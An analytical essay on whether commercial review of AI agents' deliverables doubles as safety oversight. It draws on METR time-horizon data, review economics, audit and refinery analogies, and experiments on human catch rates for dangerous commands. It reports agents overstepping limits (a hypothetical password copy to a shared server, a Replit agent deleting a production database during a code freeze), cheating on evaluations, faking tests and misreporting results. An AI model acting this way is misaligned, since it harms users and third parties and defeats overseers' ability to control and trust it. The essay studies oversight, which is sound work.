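# Does commercial review of AI agent work double as safety oversight?

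## What commercial review is and what safety oversight would require

AI agents are programs built on language models that run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages until a job looks done. They now finish many software jobs that would take a skilled engineer several hours, but they also fail at a fair share of them. Customers and employers therefore usually pay for commercial review, in which someone checks the work for defects. Safety oversight is checking that can detect and stop harmful or unauthorized conduct by an agent, no matter who is harmed. One person could do both at once, which would be convenient because commercial review already has a budget.

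In a hypothetical case, an online service charges some subscribers twice when they change plan mid-month, and a developer gives the bug to an agent. The agent traces the error to a function that counts the day of the change twice, corrects it in eleven lines and writes a test. It needs the billing database to run the test on realistic invoices, but the test server, which several teams share, has no access to it. The agent therefore copies the database password from the developer's own configuration file into a folder on the server. The tests pass, and the agent opens a pull request (a proposed code change that someone can inspect before merging it into the main code) with a short, accurate summary of the fix.

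The paid reviewer sees eleven changed lines, a new test, a green mark beside the test run, and the summary. All of it is fine, so a reviewer who reads every line carefully and approves the change has done exactly what the company pays for. But the reviewer doesn't see that the agent copied a password to a folder on the shared server, because that folder isn't part of the code. The copy appears only in the action record, the log of what the agent did while producing the deliverable, which is the finished product the customer receives. Anyone with a login on that server can now open every subscriber's billing records. The copy is a side effect, meaning a change outside what the task called for. It is also overreach, because the agent made it to help with the task but without authorization.

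### How often agents fail, and on what length of task

The company pays someone to read the fix only because the agent might have got it wrong. The chance of an error depends on the size of the job, and the usual measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives it a stated chance of success, such as 50 or 80 percent, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures difficulty, not the time an agent spends working, which is typically several times shorter than a human's.

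Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks, ranging from picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a tool for testing stock trades (eight hours) and beyond. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each agent about eight times on each one, and scored every run as a success or a failure. Then they fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. With logarithms to base 2, the curve is:

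success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50 percent horizon. When t equals h the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope β sets how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts its average on METR's own task suite at roughly 0.6. At that slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

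t = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

For 80 percent, ln 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings of the task length, or a factor of about 5. The other rates work the same way. The last column shows the results for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | Halvings below the 50% horizon | Share of the 50% horizon | For a 16-hour agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 16 hours |
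| 80% | 2.3 | about 1/5 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 3.7 | about 1/13 | 76 minutes |
| 99% | 7.7 | about 1/200 | 5 minutes |

If the billing bug would take a human two hours, the 16-hour agent has about an 86 percent chance of fixing it. About one such fix in seven is wrong, so the fixes need to be reviewed before they are merged, but the agent is still clearly useful.

The review band is the range of task lengths where this holds, between an agent's 50 percent horizon and its high-reliability horizon. What counts as high reliability depends on the buyer. METR has noted that some tasks, where errors matter and are hard to spot, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. The 16-hour agent reaches that rate only on tasks of up to about 11 minutes. Kwa and colleagues judged that the shortest tasks that could be economically relevant projects on their own take around an hour.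 So for a buyer who needs 98 percent reliability, nearly every job worth ordering from this agent, up to 16 hours, is inside the band.

The buyer cannot tell from length alone which jobs inside the band will go wrong. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would often repeat the failure, so somebody has to check the work.

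The lower edge of the band is much less certain than it looks in the table. METR does not measure the 99 percent horizon. It estimates that doing so would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each range of lengths, with well under one percent of them faulty. If two percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero. The 5-minute figure also falls where the curve fits worst. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small error in the success rate can change the 99 percent horizon a lot. The figure also depends on the choice of curve. If a task is a chain of steps and failing any one of them fails the task, success decays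 exponentially with length, and the same 16-hour agent has a 99 percent horizon of 14 minutes instead of 5.

A single model can also differ greatly from the average slope. METR (2026), testing how much its results depend on modelling choices, estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50 percent success but only a little over one hour for 80 percent. That gap is roughly tenfold, compared with fivefold for the average slope. The gap is wider partly because the model occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattens the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled.

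### The newest horizons

Sixteen hours is a convenient example because it is about as far as METR's established suite, Time Horizon 1.1, can measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this is because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The error bars were wide even below the limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour measurement. A systematic error in the human timings could shift horizons by a further factor of 2.3 in either direction, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

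In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert reports that the model cheated on some tasks, and that its horizon was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs excluded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. Cheating is a form of misbehavior, which means conduct that the user did not authorize or would object to. The spread suggests how much a check of results alone can miss. METR scores its tasks automatically, but it also has software and people search the runs for cheating, which few customers do.

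*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update adds some tasks that are far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. Progress continued on work that a program can check but lagged on work that needs judgment. When METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations, they found none of the results useful.

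That difference matters for review because the curve above describes well-specified software tasks with automatic scoring, and most paid work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. The benchmark-based 80 percent horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from a general capability index, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the figure were considerably off.

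One side of that comparison comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the same source also found agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. A success rate of 80 percent at 12 minutes and nearly half at around three hours implies a flatter curve than METR's average, and therefore a wider review band. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others on actual tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, so for now someone still has to check plenty of their work.

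### Three forms of review

A person can check an agent at three moments. They can approve a plan before the agent starts, approve single actions while it runs, and accept or reject the deliverable when it has finished.

In the billing job, the plan would have been roughly to reproduce the double charge, correct the function, add a test and run all the tests, which gives a reviewer nothing to object to. It wouldn't have mentioned the password because the agent had not yet discovered that the test machine couldn't access the database, and the person approving the plan probably didn't know either. Approving a plan takes little effort and happens early enough to prevent any harm the plan reveals. But this kind of overreach starts when the agent meets an obstacle nobody foresaw, after the plan has been approved.

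Users approve single actions through permission prompts, which appear before the agent takes each action. Of the three forms, only this one would have shown a person the copy command in time to refuse it. The command would have been one line, naming a file and a destination, among perhaps dozens of commands, nearly all harmless. Users who tire of answering prompts can often allow a whole class of commands in advance, and if that class includes copying files, the prompt never appears.

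Commercial review mostly means reading the deliverable, such as a pull request or a report, and accepting it before putting it to use. Customers naturally pay for this because the deliverable is what they bought, and a reviewer can compare it with what they asked for. But of the forms of review, it is the furthest removed from the agent's conduct, and it happens after any side effects have occurred. A reviewer could also ask for the action record, but for a two-hour fix that may run to hundreds of entries, and reading them properly could take many times longer than reading the eleven lines of the fix.

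### Four conditions for safety oversight

Commercial review works as safety oversight only if the reviewer can see the agent's conduct, recognizes it as harmful or unauthorized, has a reason to act, and can still stop or undo it.

Review of the billing job fails at the first step, because the pull request does not contain the copy. If the company attached the action record, the reviewer could find the copy command, but would also have to know that the file holds a working password and that other teams use the server. Even a reviewer who knew both might not raise the problem. Subscribers are complaining about double charges, the fix is good, the server belongs to another department, and nobody will thank the reviewer for a delay. If the reviewer does raise it, the company can delete the file and change the password, but it cannot take back a copy that somebody has already made. If the agent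 had emailed the invoices to an outside address, the company could undo even less.

If any of the four conditions fails, the conduct gets through, so modest weaknesses add up. To take invented numbers, if each condition held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only 41 percent of the time. A catch rate, the share of bad actions or defects that a reviewer stops or reports, therefore depends on all four conditions. Two of them are easily met for a defect in the code, because the faulty lines are on the screen and the customer is paying the reviewer to object to them. There is usually still time to send the change back, too. A reviewer who catches most bugs might therefore catch very few leaked passwords, without being careless about either.

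Anyone who hopes the market will pay for safety faces two questions. The first is whether the review customers buy today meets the four conditions often enough, on real work, to catch harmful side effects and misbehavior, or only shows that the job was done. The second is who will check what agents do along the way once they are so reliable at the tasks customers buy that paying a reviewer no longer makes sense.

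## What a paying customer has reason to check

A customer who pays someone to read an agent's work is buying protection against a bad deliverable, and will stop buying it once it costs more than the losses it prevents. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows where that happens.

### When review pays

Suppose the agent gets a job right with probability p. A defect that slips through costs the customer L. Review costs c per job, and the reviewer catches a share d of the defects. Without review, the customer expects to lose (1 − p)·L on each job. With review, the expected cost is c plus the losses from defects the reviewer misses, (1 − p)·(1 − d)·L. Review is therefore cheaper when

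(1 − p) · d · L > c

and it stops paying when the agent's reliability reaches

p* = 1 − c / (d · L)

If a defect costs $1,000, a review costs $60 and the reviewer catches 60 percent of defects, review pays for itself only when the chance that the work is correct is below p* = 1 − 60/(0.6 × 1,000), or 90 percent. The fix for the double charges had about an 86 percent chance of being right, so reviewing it prevents $84 of expected losses for $60. If that chance were 95 percent, the same review would prevent only $30 of expected losses, and a customer who cared only about money would merge the fix without reading it.

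In the next table, one number changes at a time. The last column gives the job lengths that correspond to p* for the agent with the 16-hour time horizon, assuming for simplicity that c and L don't depend on job length.

| Case | p* | Review pays on jobs longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 90% | 76 minutes |
| A defect costs $10,000 | 99% | 5 minutes |
| A defect costs $100 | 0% | never pays |
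| A review costs $120 | 80% | 3.2 hours |
| The reviewer catches 90% of defects | 93% | 45 minutes |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same rule for data that software reads from financial documents. A person should review an entry if its chance of being correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance of an error remaining after review. The two rules are identical if r equals (1 − p)·(1 − d). The paper also lists complications that both rules leave out: reviewers differ in skill, errors come in clusters, review causes delays, and reviewers sometimes introduce new errors.

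In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, time spent reviewing one draft delays every other task waiting for the same person, so a busy reviewer should let through riskier drafts than an idle one. If the delay costs the customer another $60 per review, p* falls from 90 to 80 percent. Companies that give agents the most work may therefore have the most reason to skip review.

Real customers rarely know p or d, so they won't stop at exactly p*. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that did have the numbers. Its prompt told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5 percent. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near that rate, even though a partial check would have been worth something. One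 model given these figures in its prompt is weak evidence about people. Still, if customers behave similarly, they will abruptly stop reviewing when it is no longer worth their time, and any safety oversight the review provided will stop too.

Review can also cost too much to be worthwhile, however reliable or unreliable the agent is. This happens whenever c is at least d·L, as in the $100 row of the table, where both are $60. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, argues that tools save money even under full review when checking is much cheaper than producing the work, as with extracting fields from forms, but not when checking costs nearly as much as making the decision. When review costs too much, a firm can do without the agent or use its work unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call work that is cheap to automate but too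 expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone", because competition pushes firms to deploy the agent anyway.

### Harm to other people

L includes only the customer's own losses, so it leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose one job in 1,000 leaks a secret belonging to another company and costs that company $100,000. The expected harm is $100 per job, more than the price of a review, but p* stays at 90 percent. If review caught three in ten of these leaks, it would save the other companies $30 per job. If everyone's losses were counted, review would be worth buying until the agent was 95 percent reliable. Between 90 and 95 percent, review saves more than it costs overall, but the customer who pays for it saves less than it costs.

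Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models the same problem in a whole economy. Firms delegate computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. As the total diverted by all agents grows, so does the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Each firm cares about that loss but takes its probability as given, since no single firm can change it much. Firms can also pay for verification. If they all verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit. But people can still be better off if firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification.

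Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied relatively little diversion, and the risk of a common loss added little to it. Those answers are opinions, not measurements, so Pinter's model is more useful for showing which costs a firm ignores than how large they are.

### Which misbehavior shows, and who pays for it

Commercial review is most likely to deal with misbehavior that shows in the deliverable and whose cost falls on the customer.

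| | The customer bears the cost | Someone else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows in the deliverable** | Faked tests | A supplier's secret key pasted into public code |
| **Does not show in the deliverable** | The customer's database wiped | Unauthorized use of another company's system |

Commercial review works best as safety oversight when an AI agent fakes tests. The tests are part of the pull request, so a reviewer can see that they pass without testing anything. The reviewer also has good reason to object, because the customer may be paying for code that doesn't work.

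A supplier's key in the code is just as visible, but the supplier suffers most of the damage. The reviewer may still flag the key out of professional habit, or because the customer could lose the supplier's trust. How reliably the reviewer does so depends on whether anyone has told them to look for such keys.

A deleted database is the opposite case, because the customer cares a great deal about it but can't discover it by reading the code. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production database and then told him, wrongly, that he could not roll back the change. The customer recovered the data himself. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly acted during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing, and also fabricated test results. One run can therefore include misbehavior from two cells of the table,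 and a reviewer who notices the visible part might find the rest.

If an agent uses another company's computers without permission to finish a job faster, the deliverable may be excellent and the customer may even benefit. A reviewer would see no sign of the intrusion in the deliverable, and the customer has little reason to pay anyone to look for it. Legal liability could make the customer pay for some of the harm to the other company, but only if somebody traces the intrusion.

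Many cases involve risks to both the paying customer and other people. The copied billing password endangers the subscribers and also the company, which would have to explain the breach. The company therefore has a reason to care, but a weaker one than the total harm would justify.

### A rough estimate of what review catches

The table suggests a simple way to estimate how much misbehavior commercial review would notice:

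share caught = share of jobs reviewed × share visible to the reviewer × share recognized

Each factor applies only to what is left after the one before it, so the last one is the share of *visible* misbehavior in *reviewed* jobs that the reviewer recognizes as misbehavior. If a company reviews 80 percent of its agents' jobs, 30 percent of misbehavior shows in the deliverable, and reviewers recognize half of what they see, they catch 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12 percent of misbehavior. Ordinary defects all show in the deliverable, so if reviewers recognize 60 percent of those they see, they catch 0.8 × 1 × 0.6, or 48 percent. These figures are also invented, and measured catch rates may be quite different.

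More careful reading would help less than one might hope. Even if reviewers recognized all the misbehavior they saw, they would catch only 24 percent of the total, because most of it is not in the material they see. Attaching the action record might raise the visible share to 90 percent. But if reviewers then recognized only a fifth of the misbehavior they saw, because it was buried among hundreds of harmless commands, they would catch about 14 percent of the total.

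The estimate probably overstates how much safety oversight the reviews provide. It counts any misbehavior the reviewer notices, even if the reviewer doesn't act or it is too late to undo the damage. It also gives a leaked test password the same weight as a stolen customer list. But a company that concentrates its reviews on the jobs most likely to go badly would catch more than the estimate. Once the agent's reliability passes p*, the first factor drops towards zero, and so does the product.

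### What reviewers and agents are rewarded for

Reviewers have limited attention, and their pay influences where they direct it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this effect for an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance, and chooses how to divide effort among the tasks. If effort is equally burdensome on every task, any positive bonus on the measured task draws all effort away from a task that nobody can measure.

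Their example is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If a careless renovation is worthless, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. This works because the model assumes that people will do some work willingly, and will divide their effort as asked when no bonus favors one task.

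A company can count the pull requests a reviewer clears and the bugs that turn up later, but it can't easily count the leaked passwords the reviewer would have found by spending another half hour on the action record. The theory predicts that the harder the company presses reviewers to improve the numbers it can count, the less often they will spend that half hour.

But this depends on the tasks competing for effort. In the general version of the model, the best bonus on the measured task is proportional to

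B1 − B2 · C12 / C22

B1 and B2 are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C12 is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. C22 is positive and is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. The bonus should be smaller if the tasks compete (C12 is positive) and larger if doing one makes the other easier (C12 is negative), because rewarding the measured task then also encourages the unmeasured one.

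Commercial review includes both situations. A reviewer looking for bugs already has the test file open, so noticing a faked test takes hardly any extra effort. The action record is a separate document, and reading it takes time away from the code. The theory is therefore a second reason to expect commercial review and safety oversight to overlap for misbehavior that shows in the deliverable, and to overlap very little for other misbehavior.

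Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer could split the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured work and another does the work that is hard to measure. Another option is to restrict what the worker can do, since constraints can substitute for incentives. For AI agents, the first could mean a salaried employee who reads only action records, and the second could mean an agent that has no access to the password file.

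*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same theory to the AI agent. If developers train an agent against an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality, the agent will put too little effort into the others. Adding tools makes this worse because two tools can interact in ways that neither shows alone. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 20 tools give at least 210. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, it will cover a shrinking share of what needs checking.

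That conclusion assumes that each aspect needs its own check, which seems too pessimistic because a single rule that blocks writing outside the project folder covers many combinations of tools. The proof also gives the direction of the distortion but not its size, which depends on how far the agent has adopted its developer's aims instead of the evaluation's. If it has adopted them almost completely, the distortion could be small.

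### The case for overlap

There is a good argument that commercial review provides a lot of safety anyway, because customers bear many of the harms themselves. The agent works in their files and databases with their passwords, so a reckless agent usually endangers its own customer first. A customer who could lose a production database has an L far above $1,000, and a higher L keeps review worth buying even when the agent is much more reliable.

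An agent that cheats by faking a test or inventing data has not delivered what the customer ordered, so even a customer who never thinks about AI safety wants to catch it. If the same tendency leads a model both to cheat and to overstep its authority, pressure against cheating might also reduce the overstepping.

Above all, review lets a person reject the agent's work before it is used. Setting up that arrangement for safety alone would be expensive. Once it exists, adding a few safety questions takes little extra work, and a reviewer who notices something strange can ask for the record of the agent's actions. Customers who review nothing also get some protection when a vendor adds safeguards after another customer's loss. According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive responded to the database deletion by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback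 and a planning-only mode.

Pinter's model includes a form of market discipline that requires no reviewer. When agents divert capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin. An agent then has more reason to do that work, but only if it gives some weight to its firm's profit.

These arguments are convincing for the items in the left-hand column of the table, especially faked tests. They are much weaker for harm to outsiders that never appears in the deliverable. Rejecting a pull request does nothing about an intrusion that ended yesterday and left no trace in the code. Two older kinds of checking show how far commercial review and safety oversight have overlapped elsewhere.

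### Financial audits and fraud

A company pays an outside auditor to check accounts that its own staff prepared, and many people assume that the auditor is also looking for fraud. Accountants in the 1890s disagreed about whether this was their job. *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities* (Chandler, 1996) describes how two English appeal rulings, in 1895 and 1896, appeared to settle the matter. In the 1896 ruling, in the Kingston Cotton Mill case, Lord Justice Lopes gave the best-known statement of an auditor's duty. He held that an auditor must use reasonable skill and care but need not start from suspicion: "He is a watchdog not a bloodhound" (reproduced in Going Concern's *#TBT*). The auditor could also believe trusted employees, provided he took reasonable care.

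The Supreme Court of Canada later applied the same test to a company whose cashier had stolen from it for nearly six years. The court held that the auditors did not have to compare the bank's daily deposit slips with the cash book unless something in the accounts gave them grounds for suspicion. The accounts were the deliverable, and the deposit slips were close to an action record.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects fraud cases from investigators every two years. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. External audits first detected 2 percent of them, although 83 percent of the victim organizations had external audits of their financial statements. Even if all those detections were at audited organizations, auditors were first to find only about one fraud in 40 there. Tips exposed 43 percent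 of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

The 2 percent is the share of frauds that an audit found first, not the share that audits can catch. It doesn't include frauds that a colleague reported before an audit could find them, or frauds that an audit deterred. The median loss was $104,000, which may be too small to matter in a large company's accounts. The survey also can't include frauds that nobody found.

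Other figures in the ACFE report better support the case for overlap. Management review first detected 13 percent of the frauds. Organizations that had it suffered a median loss of $84,000, compared with $186,000 for those without it. This doesn't prove that the review reduced losses, since well-run organizations may have both more management review and smaller frauds. But a manager who knows the daily work seems more likely to notice something odd than an outsider reading the year's accounts, and the same is probably true of code reviewers.

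An AI agent's misconduct may be easier to catch than embezzlement in some ways and harder in others. An embezzler hides the theft from auditors, while an agent that oversteps its authority to finish a job may not try to hide it. The agent's action record can also be far more complete than a dishonest cashier's paperwork. However, tips come from people who happen to see something, and an agent working alone has no colleagues to see it. Regulators also often require audits, partly to protect investors who don't choose the auditor, but they usually don't require commercial review of agents.

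### Injury rates at BP's refineries

On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up a panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety hazards from process safety hazards. The first are slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. The second are leaks, excess pressure and failing equipment, which can cause explosions.

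BP had emphasized personal safety and improved it significantly. The panel found that the company then took its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which "created a false sense of confidence". The injury figures were accurate, but they did not measure process safety. Similarly, a company could see fewer and fewer defects in its agents' work and conclude that the agents were behaving well, without having measured their behavior.

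The panel's charter barred it from investigating the causes of the Texas City accident, so its report doesn't show that the misreading caused the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) did investigate the causes, and it called on BP to use new indicators to measure safety performance.

BP's experience also weakens one argument for overlap, that customers will check for safety problems if they would bear the losses themselves. BP had a strong financial reason to prevent an explosion at its own refinery, but failed to because its managers were tracking the wrong measure. A customer whose own database is at risk could make the same mistake.

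Refineries are an imperfect guide to AI agents. A fall from a ladder and a ruptured pipe have different causes, so a low rate of falls is weak evidence that the pipes are safe. Defects and misbehavior in an AI agent's work may be more closely connected, since one model produces both. Major refinery accidents are also rare, which makes it hard to measure their risk directly, but a company that runs thousands of agent jobs a week could search a random sample of the action records for overreach and compare the results with its defect rate.

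## Experiments on what human reviewers catch

The estimate of what review catches used invented catch rates. Several experiments have measured real ones by showing people something bad and counting how many objected. These range from about one in seven for dangerous commands to about two in three for a well-known security flaw in code.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. It tested permission prompts, the one form of review in which a person could have stopped the agent from copying the billing password. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.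 The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which a classifier judges each action instead of asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

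| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers weren't good at spotting what the classifier missed, a skill that might have made them worth adding. They refused 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, but would have refused about 17 if they had done as well on these as on the commands it blocked.

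Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. In the much smaller user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

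### How far the 13.6 percent can be trusted

With over a thousand testers, the sampling error is small, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11.5 to 15.7 percent. It's much less clear whether the testers behaved like customers. They were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the project. A developer whose production database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt.

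Other features of the experiment probably made the testers' job easier than a customer's. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which many harmful commands are not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

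The comparison with the classifier is weaker evidence than the human figure. Anthropic built the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so it should do best on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 percent. This one evidently doesn't block everything, since only about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of the companies using it, include a denial, but that figure doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

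Anthropic was also justifying a product change. It published the results a week before making auto mode the default on several plans, and it advertises that the mode lets agents work longer without interruption. This is a reason to want a replication, although only a very large bias could have reduced a good catch rate to the measured 13.6 percent.

Some evidence from real work is consistent with this. Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These users had their own projects at stake. But they weren't assigned to a mode at random, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the two groups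 may have differed in other ways.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests wear people down and that auto mode is the better choice. He also pointed to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that the classifier let through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

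The experiment's main limit as evidence about commercial review is that the testers approved single actions and never judged a finished piece of work. It shows that people are poor at stopping a rare dangerous command among many harmless ones, but it gives little evidence of how well a paid reviewer reads a pull request.

### Overreach in a simulated day

People did much better in an experiment where overreach was common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved or denied each action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and allowed 94 percent of the actions the task required.

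Their decisions varied a lot with the action:

| Overreach | Share of the 34 who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. A traveler may be glad the assistant called the airport without being asked. Yan therefore distinguishes what the task authorized from what the user wanted, and the blocking rate measures only the first. The participants may have recognized more overreach than they blocked.

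A second group of 44 participants saw only the actions that a model had referred to them. On this script, the model referred 10 of the 18 actions, including all 7 cases of overreach. The participants still approved 46 percent of the overreach. Better detection would not have helped, because the remaining failures all came from people who approved an action after reading an accurate description of it.

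The third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. After adjustment, Yan estimates that this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. Part of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The three groups rated their sense of control similarly, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much overreach gets through.

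People who watch an agent work on a screen may catch a bad step in the task but miss a change somewhere else. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push users towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the pattern when they supervised the agent. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

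### Code that passed its tests

Developers may be more careful with finished code than with actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. It found that practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure about data use and other background activity.

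Two METR studies show how much careful review of finished code can add to automatic tests. In the first, METR (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as is.

Four of the 15 pull requests had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality problems. Only one failed at the core task. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. That is a rough judgment about very few pull requests, but it shows that the reviewers asked for much more than a working program.

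For the second study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three open-source projects, who decide what goes into the code. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without being told whether a model or a person had written each one. All the AI code in the main analysis had passed an automatic grader. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, the maintainers would have rejected between half and two thirds of it, depending on the model.

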